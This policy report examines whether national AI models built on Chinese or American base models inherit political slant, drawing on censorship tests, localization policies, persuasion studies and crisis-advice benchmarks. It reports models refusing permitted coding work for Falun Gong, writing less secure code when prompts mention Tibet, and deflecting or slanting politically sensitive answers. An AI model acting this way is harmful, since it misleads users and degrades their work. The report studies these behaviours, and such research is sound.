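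The wording of the answers is stronger evidence of inheritance than the percentages. In one answer, Derivative C stated that Taiwan is an inseparable part of China and that the Chinese government opposes separatism. Derivative D called the Uyghur independence movement "illegal, violent and destructive". Japanese developers had no obvious reason to teach a model either answer.

The percentages need more caution because any model trained to be careful would tend to refuse or hedge on many of the questions. One asks how to use false information and inflammatory rhetoric to win support for Uyghur independence. Refusing to help spread false information isn't a sign of Chinese censorship, and Llama refused some of these questions too. The search for stock phrases can also miss political content, because an answer that recites the official position on Taiwan without first apologising counts as an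 ordinary answer. Ito and Takaguchi partly dealt with this by reading individual responses, which confirmed that the political content had fallen in A and B.

Ito and Takaguchi don't name the four models, so readers can't compare each one with its own base. All four had continued pre-training on Japanese text, so that step alone can't explain why A and B lost the restrictions while C and D kept them. A and B might have started from pre-trained versions of Qwen and C and D from chat versions, or A and B might have had more thorough post-training. The study doesn't determine the cause.

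The language of the questions matters as well. Japanese customers will mostly ask in Japanese, and a model can behave quite differently there.

### Tests in Japan, Malaysia, Singapore and the Emirates

*Guided Intelligence* covers more countries and languages but quantifies its results less. Colville and colleagues wrote it for the China Media Project, a research group in Taipei, with funding from the Swedish Psychological Defence Agency. They tested Chinese models and derivatives from ten companies, repeating a question three times when they doubted the first answer. They found that none was completely free of what they call information guidance, which includes refusals, official slogans ("hard propaganda") and answers that play down criticism and dwell on achievements ("soft propaganda").

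The clearest case of inheritance that Colville and colleagues found is a Japanese model built on a chat version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Its developer, Abeja, has received 100 million yen in grants from Japan's economy ministry. When the researchers asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model briefly listed the allegations and added the Chinese government's denials. In one reply it described itself as Alibaba's product and said it was inclined to support Beijing's official position.

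Abeja's model also gave different accounts of a territorial dispute depending on the names used in the question. When asked about the Senkaku Islands, the Japanese name, its answer stated that Japan controls them. When the question also included the Chinese name, Diaoyu, its answer described them as Chinese territory since ancient times. A Japanese official who tried only the Japanese name would have missed the second answer.

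NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users, also shows that test results can depend on a question's wording and language. The Malaysian company Zetrix built it on DeepSeek's V3 with help from DeepSeek's staff. When asked in English about Taiwan's history as "its own country", NurAI gave a balanced answer. When the researchers changed "its" to "it's", it replied that Taiwan had always been an inalienable part of China. In Malay, it described support for Taiwan's democracy as contrary to an Islamic perspective that recognises the One-China principle.

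That last answer puts a Chinese position into local religious language, so it doesn't look like a plain copy of DeepSeek. It could have come from the base model, the Malaysian training material, or both. Two Indonesian newspapers that NurAI used as sources have cooperation agreements with Chinese state media, so some of the slant may have come from them rather than from DeepSeek. Colville and colleagues tested NurAI as a finished product, so its hidden instructions or filters could also have affected the answers.

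Evasive answers don't prove that a model inherited its politics from the model it was built on. When asked in English about abuses in Emirati-run prisons in Yemen, K2 Think, an Emirati model built on Alibaba's Qwen, gave the facts. In Arabic, it called the same information unreliable and mentioned the UAE government's denials. Alibaba had little reason to protect the Emirates' reputation, so local training or slanted Arabic sources seem likelier causes. Colville and colleagues, however, thought the rhetoric resembled Beijing's.

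For Singapore, the researchers tested a version of SEA-LION 4 built on Qwen3. It repeated official Chinese positions in some languages but not others, though they don't report which languages or how often. They used a compressed copy, which takes up less memory. This is a possible weakness, because they warn that compression has sometimes brought restrictions back in retrained models. When they had to use compressed models, they did check them against other copies.

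Models from private companies outside Asia can also inherit the politics of the Chinese models they are built on. Most of the models tested from Bespoke Labs, a Californian company that builds on Qwen and DeepSeek, kept to the Chinese government's line.

*Guided Intelligence* is good evidence that national models can inherit the politics of the foreign models they are built on, but poor evidence of how often they do. One slanted answer is enough for a model not to count as "completely free" of guidance, and the researchers chose subjects where they expected slant. They report no refusal rates for the derivatives. They also tested no derivatives of Llama or Gemma, so they can't show how often a national model built on an American one would give a similar answer.

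### Why developers leave the restrictions in

Most developers probably don't intend to keep Beijing's positions. A company that wants a good Japanese-language assistant for factories will test its Japanese and its accuracy, and may never ask it about Tibet. Colville and colleagues add that thorough retraining costs money and requires knowledge of Chinese politics that most developers lack.

They also think European law could discourage retraining. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that substantially retrains a model can take on the heavier duties of a "provider", while one that only offers someone else's model to the public has fewer obligations. A company that wants to release a product quickly therefore has a reason to change the model as little as possible.

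A new base model can bring new restrictions even if the national developer's own training stays the same. Qwen 2.5 would discuss the Tiananmen killings in several languages, while Qwen3 refused questions that the older model had answered. Qwen3 also defended Beijing's conduct in Xinjiang when prompted in English, but cited Beijing's critics in Thai and Hindi. A developer who switched to Qwen3 for better reasoning would have had to repeat the political tests to notice the change.

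In the first half of 2025, the Chinese model family Qwen was the base for 39% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to figures that Colville and colleagues cite. The licences for many Chinese open models don't require developers to tell users which base model they used, so citizens may not know that a national chatbot was built on a Chinese model.

### Evidence that retraining can work

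The two Japanese models with no refusals are the best evidence that a derivative can lose its parent's restrictions. Ito and Takaguchi also read some of the answers, so the result does not rest only on the absence of stock refusal phrases. Two models are too few to show how often this happens, but they do show that a model built on Qwen need not refuse what Qwen refuses.

The other tests provide weaker evidence in the same direction. SEA-LION avoided official messaging in some languages. NurAI answered some questions that are sensitive in China more openly in Malay and Indonesian than in English. Its developers had specifically adapted it to Malay and Indonesian, which may have replaced some of DeepSeek's behavior. However, DeepSeek's original model might also have been more open in those languages.

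Colville and colleagues are more pessimistic. They also examined versions of Chinese models whose developers had tried to remove censorship, and found that none had removed all the official guidance. These versions could still be a large improvement. A model that no longer refuses to discuss Tiananmen may still describe Chinese policy in Tibet in the government's terms. Refusals are likely to disappear first because developers can easily notice and count them.

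NurAI gave a new answer to the question in its usual form, but the old answer when the question contained an apostrophe typo. This suggests that retraining may sometimes mask a restriction without removing it. One reply can't establish this, since models often give different answers to the same question. Still, a ministry should try several wordings before it decides that a restriction is gone.

### What a decisive test would compare

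None of these studies compares a derivative with both its own base and a similar derivative of a non-Chinese model. Without both comparisons, it is hard to tell what a model inherited and what its new developer added.

SEA-LION is a good candidate for testing this because version 4 has been built on both Qwen3 and Gemma 3, at similar sizes of 32 and 27 billion parameters. Researchers could ask the same questions of the original Qwen3, the original Gemma 3, and the SEA-LION version of each. The invented figures below show how often each model might avoid questions about Taiwan.

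| | Original model | SEA-LION version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 40% | 15% |
| Gemma | 5% | 5% |

The gap between Qwen and Gemma is 35 points before the Singaporean training and 10 points after it. Local training would have removed about 70% of the difference, and the remaining 10 points would be inherited. If both SEA-LION versions had instead ended up at 15%, something in AI Singapore's training would be the more likely explanation. The comparison works only if both versions received the same regional training. If they didn't, researchers would have to give identical training to fresh copies of Qwen and Gemma.

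Researchers should ask about China, about the country that commissioned the model, and about a third country with no special connection to either. Without the third country, a model that avoids political questions in general could look pro-Chinese. Researchers should ask in every language the ministry expects its citizens to use, repeat each question several times, and vary the wording and place names. They should run uncompressed copies of the models on their own machines, without web search or filters. Reviewers who don't know which model wrote an answer should then check it for deflection and slant as well as refusal.

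The same design would work for national models built on American ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused the Oversight Board's flyer requests only for restrictive countries. A researcher could send the same requests in Kazakh and English to a national model built on Llama 4, to the original Llama 4, and to a comparable national model built on Qwen.

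## Can a country have a model's values changed, and whose values result?

A country can change a model's values by retraining an open-weight model or by asking a developer to adapt a closed one. The adapted model may still not match what the country's people believe. Tests in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore found gaps between people's views and models' answers, even for models built or trained for the region. A government may also want a model to reflect its own positions rather than its citizens' opinions.

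### Four kinds of localization

The simplest kind of localization is language. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, gives the example of a ChatGPT fluent in the UAE's Arabic dialect.

Legal compliance means withholding what a country's law forbids. In a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, a user who asks about gay rights might get a message that the request breaks local law.

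Adapting a model to cultural norms mostly affects its advice. If someone asks whether to move a frail parent into a care home, a model adapted for Singapore might put more weight on children's duty to look after their parents.

A model can also adopt a government's official political positions, for example by telling citizens that a disputed island has always belonged to their country.

These categories can overlap. If a country outlaws criticism of its king, a model that praises him and omits his failures follows both the law and the official line.

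### OpenAI's rules for adapting ChatGPT

In May 2025, OpenAI began offering governments a version of ChatGPT customised for their language and culture (OpenAI, 2025). In February 2026, OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) set out how far such changes could go.

Some of OpenAI's rules apply wherever anyone uses its models, including in government projects. The company says it won't allow its models to enable persecution or mass surveillance, or let anyone use them for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". It makes further promises only for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. In those products, localization may change the language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If OpenAI is legally required to remove something, it must tell the user in each affected answer what type of information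 is missing and why. It must also identify any information it has added.

| Promise | OpenAI's own consumer products | Other services using its models |
|---|---|---|
| No persecution, mass surveillance or manipulation | Yes | Yes |
| Protection of privacy | Yes | Yes |
| Easy access to safety-critical information | Yes | Not promised |
| Localization won't change the substance or balance of facts | Yes | Not promised |
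| Notice of content removed or added | Yes | Not promised |

So if the ministry built its pensions chatbot on an OpenAI model, citizens would have no promise from OpenAI that the chatbot would tell them when it left something out.

The promise about facts also has an exception. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public document on how its models should behave, allows localization to override its binding principles only to comply with the law. A government with broad speech laws could therefore get much of what it wants even in the consumer product. If it banned criticism of its ruler, ChatGPT might give only the favourable half of an answer, with a notice that the rest was removed for legal reasons. The notice is still valuable, because the deflections and slanted answers found in other models come without one.

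In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also promises never to intentionally compromise objectivity through hidden instructions in its own products. That wouldn't cover a slant a model picked up from state media by accident. The rule about facts also does little to limit advice. There is no agreed fact about how much adults owe their parents, so OpenAI could presumably give Singaporeans and Americans different advice about it without breaking the rule.

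### Estonia's version for students

OpenAI's example of localization is a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods. It is part of a national programme called AI Leap. The programme's pilot year covered all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers, according to Apolitical's *AI Leap*. Students got access in late January 2026, after Estonia changed the law to allow AI in formal teaching. In May the education minister said about half of the students were using it, according to Fintech Baltic. Eurydice's *Estonia* reports that the programme is expanding across general and vocational schools in the 2026/27 school year.

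Estonian scientists worked on the chatbot with OpenAI scientists and built it around the idea that students should direct their own learning, according to The Innovator. The adaptation therefore has more to do with how the chatbot teaches than with the views it expresses.

History lessons would be a harder test. Estonian schools teach that the Soviet Union occupied the country, which the Russian government disputes. A chatbot that followed the Estonian curriculum would repeat an official position, but one the evidence supports well. OpenAI's rule about the balance of facts could allow this, as long as someone other than the ministry checked the facts.

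### The UAE's version for government

On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti reported that the company was working with the Emirati firm G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE. OpenAI officials said this version was for the government's use. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

This account comes from a single anonymous source describing what the customer wanted, and the two sides were still working out the details, so it doesn't show that OpenAI agreed. The aim is believable, though, because G42's chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. The method is also practical. OpenAI adapts ChatGPT through post-training, and Bladon and Bent's tests of base and chat models suggest that post-training can shift a model's political preferences.

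OpenAI has since expanded its work with Abu Dhabi. On 2 November 2026 it signed four agreements there, covering government, investment and energy. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* that, under one of them, officials use OpenAI's models to check applications for permits and certificates against the emirate's rules. The first pilot covers food imports. Officials can trace each assessment to a particular rule, and they make the final decisions. The models run in data centres inside the UAE. Under another agreement, OpenAI and a G42 subsidiary will spend five years bringing OpenAI's models to government, businesses and schools.

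According to *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026), a senior official said the partnership began early in 2026. That is around the time of Albergotti's report, but the two may have been describing different projects. The state news agency's account of the agreements, published by Gulf News as *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026), doesn't mention a ChatGPT that follows the monarchy's line. A state agency would have little reason to advertise one, so the omission is weak evidence either way.

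Whether the reported aim fits OpenAI's policy depends on who would use the chatbot. In the consumer version of ChatGPT, presenting the monarchy's line as fact would break the promise about the balance of facts, unless Emirati law required it, in which case OpenAI would have to tell users. Albergotti reports that this version will stay available in the UAE, with notices where the law restricts an answer. Only the rules for all deployments would clearly apply to a separate version for civil servants, and those rules probably wouldn't stop officials from using a model to draft speeches in the government's voice, which press offices already write.

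It is more worrying when a government uses such a model in a service for citizens, such as a pensions chatbot. A person who asked the chatbot about a protest could get the government's account of it with no sign that it came from the government. OpenAI would have to decide whether this counted as manipulation by an important customer.

A separate version for the UAE has the advantage of making its preferences less likely to affect what users elsewhere, such as an Estonian student, read. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, warn that companies may apply the strictest government's rules to all their users because adapting a model for each region is expensive.

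### Do regional models know more about local culture?

It is easier to test whether a model knows a country's customs than whether it shares the country's values. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) gave about 80 models multiple-choice questions in English and 13 other languages. Some questions required local knowledge, and others were not tied to any culture.

The researchers needed both culturally neutral questions and questions about Greece because a model that does badly in Greek may read Greek poorly or know little about Greece. The neutral questions show how much accuracy the model loses by working in Greek instead of English. If it loses less on the questions about Greece, asking in Greek must be bringing out local knowledge that asking in English doesn't.

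Zhang and colleagues estimated each model's ability, allowing for some questions being harder than others. They then subtracted its ability in English from its ability in the local language, so a positive number in the first two columns below means the models did better in the local language. The last column is the second minus the first. The averages for general models follow from the differences Zhang and colleagues report.

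| | Neutral questions | Local questions | Local-knowledge advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models, Greek | −0.77 | −0.26 | 0.51 |
| Krikri-8B, adapted to Greek | −0.44 | +0.39 | 0.83 |
| General models, Arabic | −0.75 | −0.05 | 0.70 |
| AceGPT-v2-8B, adapted to Arabic | −0.23 | +0.31 | 0.54 |

These numbers are differences in log-odds. Krikri's +0.39 means its odds of answering a question about Greece correctly were about 1.5 times as high in Greek as in English.

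After adaptation, both the Greek and the Arabic model answered local questions better in the local language. But only the Greek model had a larger local-knowledge advantage than the general models. The Arabic model's improvement seems to have come mostly from better Arabic. Zhang and colleagues tested only five adapted models. The local-knowledge advantage grew in two Greek models and a Polish one, and fell slightly in the Persian and Arabic ones.

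The general models showed a knowledge advantage for the local language in 98% of model-language pairs. Weak language skills often cancelled it out, so for most languages, translating the question into English worked as well or better. The four closed American models in the study, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, mostly did better in the local language. A ministry that rents one of these should therefore usually get better answers about local matters by asking in its own language, while one that runs a small general model may do better to translate.

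In countries without a free press, prompting a model in the local language can produce local propaganda as well as local knowledge. Waight and colleagues found that models tend to describe the governments of such countries more favourably in the national language.

### Do they share local values?

A model can describe arranged marriage accurately without reflecting local opinions of it. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested values more directly in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, using a dataset called Re³Culture. They recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, including at least 150 from each country. Participants filled in values questionnaires, then ranked the values that mattered to them in realistic dilemmas about subjects such as family and work.

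Yao and colleagues compared the answers of each country's full sample with those of general models, regional models and models trained on cultural data. They also tested random subsets of the same participants, to see how closely a smaller group of real people would match the full sample.

Without instructions, the models' answers matched poorly. Telling a model to answer as a member of the culture helped, including for the regional and culture-trained models, but a substantial gap remained between even these models and the random groups of people. So a regional model may be an improvement, but its label is not good evidence that it represents the region. The test had models imitate people answering questions, so it is less informative about the advice the models would give a user.

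The models also matched some groups better than others. They were closer to adults under 45 than to older adults. In Singapore, they were closer to the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities than to smaller groups such as Eurasians. In nearly every culture, the models came closer to what participants thought their society expected than to what participants themselves believed.

A model that perfectly matched a country's average values would still leave many people out. On one questionnaire, demographic groups within a country differed by 0.306 on average, compared with 0.354 between countries. Averages are also a poor guide to particular decisions, since even a person's own questionnaire answers correctly predicted which of two values they would rank higher in a dilemma only about 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For instance, people ranked conformity above independence on questions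 about law and justice, but independence above conformity for personal life choices.

Asking citizens which chatbot answers they prefer may not work either. Yao and colleagues examined users' explanations of their preferences in an older collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects. Users mentioned agreement with the answer's values in only 11.4% of the explanations, and helpfulness in 55.7%. A government that trained a model on such ratings would mostly teach it to be helpful.

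### When a government and its people disagree

A regional model can leave out information people might want. In 2024, journalists compared models' answers about Suharto, the general who ruled Indonesia for three decades. Llama 2 and GPT-4 mentioned his poor human rights record, while Singapore's SEA-LION focused on his achievements, according to the South China Morning Post's *Singapore builds ChatGPT-alike to better represent Southeast Asian languages, cultures*.

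This was one question to an early version of SEA-LION, which AI Singapore trained from scratch and has since replaced several times. The model may simply have learned from text that praised Suharto, so its answer doesn't show that any government asked for a flattering one. Nuurrianti Jalli, a communications researcher, warned at the time that models trained on censored or one-sided text might fail to mention abuses and corruption. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore replied that Western models had "a very particular West Coast American bias" and that his team was trying to restore some balance.

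Both concerns are reasonable. Indonesians may well judge Suharto differently from Californians, perhaps giving more weight to economic growth or public order. That would justify a different judgement of him, but not leaving out the abuses, which people need to know about to weigh them against his achievements. OpenAI's distinction between tone and the balance of facts is useful here, although the company's promise covers only some products.

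The finding about social expectations suggests another way official views could enter a model. Where a government controls the press, people's sense of what their society expects partly reflects what the government publishes. A developer who sincerely tried to represent the population could therefore end up closer to the government's position than to people's private beliefs. Yao and colleagues didn't test this, but they warn that perceived expectations can favour visible norms and miss less visible opinions.

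Governments can also impose their views deliberately. Ball and Hackemann argue that the methods developers use to make models safe work equally well for censorship. Training examples can teach a model to refuse questions about a massacre, just as they can teach it to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. Removing a subject from the pre-training text has the deepest effect but is expensive, while changing the model's hidden instructions costs almost nothing and takes effect immediately. Better safety methods could therefore make censorship cheaper and harder to evade.

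They acknowledge that societies disagree about where free speech ends and hate speech begins, so they define misuse narrowly. Their definition covers uses that violate internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, and uses that serve a few powerful actors at the expense of everyone else. They favour independent tests of political bias and a wide choice of competing models over stopping alignment research.

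### May elected governments set the rules?

One reply is that somebody has to decide what a model may say, and an elected government has a better claim than a foreign company to decide for its citizens. Ball and Hackemann's own examples lend this some support. They describe how Elon Musk had his company's Grok model changed when he disliked its answers, and voters could not remove him for it. Germany bans Holocaust denial, and few people would call a chatbot that followed this law a tool of tyranny.

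Ball and Hackemann consider a related objection, that constitutions and independent courts prevent democratic governments from misusing AI. They answer that these safeguards work only where the rule of law is strong and the state can check what models, including foreign ones, do.

The reply is convincing for general laws that a parliament passes in public and courts can review. It is much weaker for a model's answers about the government itself. Voters need information about the government to decide whether to keep it in office, so winning one election can't entitle it to control what they learn before the next. The reply also does little to justify the UAE's reported request, because voters there can't remove the monarchy.

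This is also why the missing promise of notice matters for government services. A citizen who learns that the law removed part of an answer can challenge that law in court or vote against the people who passed it. But if a ministry quietly has its chatbot trained to defend the police, citizens may never learn that there is anything to challenge.

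## What difference do a foreign model's values make in use?

A foreign model's values probably make little difference in most everyday tasks. They matter more to people who rely on a single model for answers about foreign affairs. A model's slant changes a decision only if someone asks about a subject where the model is slanted, gets a slanted answer, believes it and acts on it. There is good evidence that models slant some answers and that chatbots can change people's minds when instructed to, but very little on whether a Chinese model's own slant changes what foreign users think, let alone what they do.

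A slanted chatbot can have many users and still change few minds. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a million people use a national chatbot, 2% of them ask about a subject on which it is slanted, and a quarter of those get a slanted answer. That is 5,000 people, and if one in twenty of them changes their mind, the total is 250. The real numbers are unknown, partly because the available usage figures cover users, visits or tokens, not political questions. An analyst at a foreign ministry who asks about Taiwan every day would be much more likely than the average user to get slanted answers.

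### How often do the answers differ?

*Analysis of LLM Bias* (2025) compared 1,200 answers from DeepSeek-R1 with 1,200 from OpenAI's o3-mini-high in each of three scripts. In English, one DeepSeek answer and two OpenAI answers contained Chinese propaganda. In simplified Chinese, 82 DeepSeek answers (6.8%) and 58 OpenAI answers (4.8%) did, so switching to the American model would have cut the number of such answers by less than a third. CEIAS found more slant in English than this paper did, but many of CEIAS's questions were deliberately political.

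How much the models differ also depends on which country's politics the question is about. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave American election-survey questions to the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the Emirati Falcon. Most of the base models' answers were near the political centre, but all three chat versions answered much like strong Democrats. Post-training therefore seems to make models from different countries answer more alike on American domestic policy, whereas Bladon and Bent found that it mostly made their answers on China differ more. A user who asks about gun control may get much the same answer from any of the three chat models.

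### Do people believe a slanted chatbot?

The largest set of experiments tested models instructed to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Training a model for persuasion made it as much as 51% more persuasive, and better prompts made it as much as 27% more persuasive. Where these methods made models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate.

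Foreign models with a political slant aren't usually used to persuade people, though. Aldahoul and colleagues also randomly assigned American voters to discuss a policy issue with a model. The voters moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position on average, but this shift came from the conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue one side. Those conversations moved opinions by over 10 points more than ordinary ones did. Ordinary conversations had no detectable effect, and the results were precise enough to rule out even the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

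*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) is less reassuring. Its participants talked to a liberal, conservative or neutral model without knowing which. Whatever their own party, those given a biased model shifted towards its bias, both in their opinions and in how they divided up an imaginary budget. This is one of the few results that show an effect on decisions.

A Chinese model answering a question about Taiwan falls somewhere between these two experiments, because nobody has told it to persuade the user but its training may have given it a firm position. One of the biased-model experiments used unfamiliar topics, and Taiwan's legal status is probably less familiar to most Chileans than gun control is to Americans. Conversations about foreign affairs may therefore influence users even though ordinary conversations about American policy showed no effect.

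Two studies used a Chinese model. One of them, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, December 2025), had about 6,500 participants and used four models, including DeepSeek-V3, to argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. Likely Trump voters who talked to a model supporting Kamala Harris moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month. The participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the results may not carry over to real campaigns.

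The other study, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), had DeepSeek-V3 try to steer people towards particular quiz answers. People followed its suggestion about 63% of the time, compared with 59% for human persuaders, a difference that could be due to chance. DeepSeek can therefore persuade people, but in both studies the researchers chose what it argued for, so neither tested the effect of its own politics.

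*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested whether Americans are less persuaded by a chatbot they believe is Chinese. In the study, 403 American adults debated either government surveillance or social media with a chatbot. Half were told that it was American and half that it was Chinese, but everyone was talking to GPT-4o. Participants moved about 10 points towards the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale. The label made no detectable difference to this shift, although those told the chatbot was Chinese trusted its intentions less before the debate.

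Some of those 10 points may not be due to persuasion, because the experiment had no group that skipped the debate, but this doesn't affect the comparison between the labels. Neither topic was about China, however, and Americans might be more suspicious of a Chinese chatbot that defended Beijing's claim to Taiwan. Still, the result suggests that telling citizens where a model comes from would do little by itself to protect them.

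*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found no evidence that a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet persuaded more people than a 30- to 60-second campaign video.

### Advice in a foreign-policy crisis

Governments may also use models to help analyse crises, where one bad recommendation could do more damage than thousands of slanted chats. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 on 400 expert-written scenarios. In one, a country has renounced a border treaty and the model must recommend either accepting the existing border or sending in troops. Putting different real countries into the scenarios produced 66,473 questions.

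In a benchmark from CSIS, a Washington think tank, Alibaba's Qwen2, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended escalation significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. *Hawkish AI?*, CSIS's follow-up, found that DeepSeek-V3 behaved like the three more hawkish models. CSIS emphasised the resemblance to Qwen2, but Gemini and Llama are American. The smaller Llama also recommended force far more often than the larger one, so even models from the same company can give very different advice.

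The models' advice also depended on the country they were advising. When given only two options, Qwen2, Gemini and the smaller Llama recommended force to the United States and the United Kingdom more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. A British official could therefore get unusually aggressive advice from an American model as well as a Chinese one.

The same team tested eight newer models, four American and four Chinese, in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). In crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for Zhipu's GLM. Both of those models are Chinese, and the researchers don't attribute the differences between models to where the developers are based.

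Almost all of those answers were threats. Every model recommended actually using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, a commentary published before the May 2026 Trump–Xi summit, had put DeepSeek's figure above 10%. The team's August paper is the better source because it gives its full methods and data.

The answers also varied from run to run. The researchers asked every question five times, and the models gave the same answer each time for only 43% of the crisis questions. DeepSeek recommended a nuclear option in some runs but not others for 42% of the crisis questions. An official who asked only once could easily mistake a chance answer for the one the model usually gives.

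The choice of model made almost no difference on the nuclear question that matters most to many middle powers, which is whether to seek weapons of their own. Every model advised against it at least 99% of the time when asked about countries such as Japan, South Korea, Germany and Brazil.

The format of a test can matter more than the developer's nationality. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested three American models in long simulated crises instead of with single questions, and all three readily crossed the nuclear threshold. Language matters too, as *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Both of the team's benchmarks were entirely in English, so a Japanese ministry can't assume the results apply to its own use. None of these tests shows whether officials would follow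 the advice.

### Less secure code for politically sensitive customers

Political training may also affect tasks unrelated to politics. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike had DeepSeek-R1 write code for 50 ordinary tasks and sometimes added an irrelevant detail about the customer to the model's instructions.

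Without any such detail, 19% of the code had security flaws. The figure rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, an increase of about 8 percentage points, or 43% in relative terms. CrowdStrike describes the increase as "almost 50%", which could be misread as meaning that half the code was unsafe. With five attempts at each task, there were roughly 68 flawed answers out of 250, compared with 48 without the detail.

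Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects CrowdStrike of picking out its most dramatic results. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of customer and place, so a few would probably look bad by chance. It says that mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code, but gives an exact rate only for the Tibetan control system.

When CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1's downloaded weights without DeepSeek's filters, the model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the code in detail. Western models almost always agreed to such requests.

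CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write unsafe code. It suggests that political training may have taught the model negative associations with certain groups, which then affected its other work. This is a plausible guess, but the test can't confirm it.

DeepSeek made a smaller version of R1 by training Meta's Llama on the full model's answers, and this version often showed an even stronger effect. A national developer that trains an American model on a Chinese model's outputs could therefore introduce the same problem. R1 dates from January 2025, and CrowdStrike's results don't cover DeepSeek's current models.

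### Estonia's assessment of DeepSeek

The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service has gone further than the researchers and called DeepSeek a threat. In *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* (2026), it concludes that Beijing aims to instil a distorted world view in the West, and that DeepSeek is one of its tools.

The service's examples concern Estonia's security. When asked about Russia's attack on Ukraine, DeepSeek devoted about 80% of its answer to China's official position, which the question hadn't mentioned. It wouldn't say whether Russia had committed crimes in Bucha, the Ukrainian town where civilians were killed in 2022. It also avoided discussing a Chinese ambassador's claim that former Soviet republics lack effective status in international law. Its answers about older events, such as Estonia's restoration of independence in 1991, were fairly neutral.

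These omissions would matter to an Estonian who used DeepSeek to follow the war. But the government service that reported them was giving its judgement, not running an experiment. It doesn't say how many questions it asked or how it chose its examples, and it didn't measure whether anyone's views changed. The examples are also weak evidence of what Beijing intends, because a model trained to satisfy Chinese regulators at home could give the same answers abroad even if nobody planned to influence Estonians.

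### Does it matter if most people use AI for other things?

The main argument against worrying is that people mostly use AI for coding, translation and office work, where political differences seldom appear. CEIAS got clear answers on most economic and technical topics, even from the models that recited official slogans about human rights. The argument is a good one for the pensions chatbot, because a citizen who wants to know when a payment will arrive has little reason to care what the model would say about Tibet.

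It is weaker for newsrooms, schools and foreign ministries, where political questions are part of the work. Office tasks such as translation and summarising can also involve political text. None of the experiments described here tested whether Chinese models slant translations or summaries.

Users can also compare several models. Anyone who doubts DeepSeek's account of Bucha can quickly ask ChatGPT the same question. But users may see no reason to check an answer that leaves something out.

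Comparing models also works less well in some languages. In simplified Chinese, the OpenAI model gave about 70% as many propaganda answers as DeepSeek. A Chinese speaker in Malaysia or Singapore who asked both could sometimes get the same slant from each and take the agreement as confirmation. Asking again in English would probably help more than trying another model in Chinese.

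## Which strategy suits which middle power?

A country that makes something the AI supply chain can't easily replace can trade it for access. A country with less to offer usually does better to align with one supplier and keep a downloaded model in reserve. How much guaranteed access is worth to either depends on how far the best closed models are ahead of the free ones. None of the main strategies does much to control a model's output, so governments have to address it when they buy.

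### Chatham House's four paths

Chatham House describes four strategies: specialize, align, share and hedge.

A country that specializes puts its money into one or two parts of the supply chain and tries to become hard to replace, as the Netherlands did with ASML. This is expensive, and the government has to guess which parts will still matter in ten years. It also has to stop foreigners from buying the companies that succeed. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million, a sale that Chatham House now counts as a major strategic loss for Britain. Specializing works only if American or Chinese suppliers keep needing the product and will offer access to AI in return.

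A country that aligns with one superpower commits to its technology in exchange for access, lower costs and often military protection. It loses access to the rival's technology and has few options if its partner's priorities change. Chatham House calls this a bet that the superpower will remain willing and able to supply it.

Countries that pool resources buy computing power together, train joint models and negotiate as a group. They have to trust each other and hold members to their promises. The strategy also depends on suppliers being unable to split the group by offering one member a better deal.

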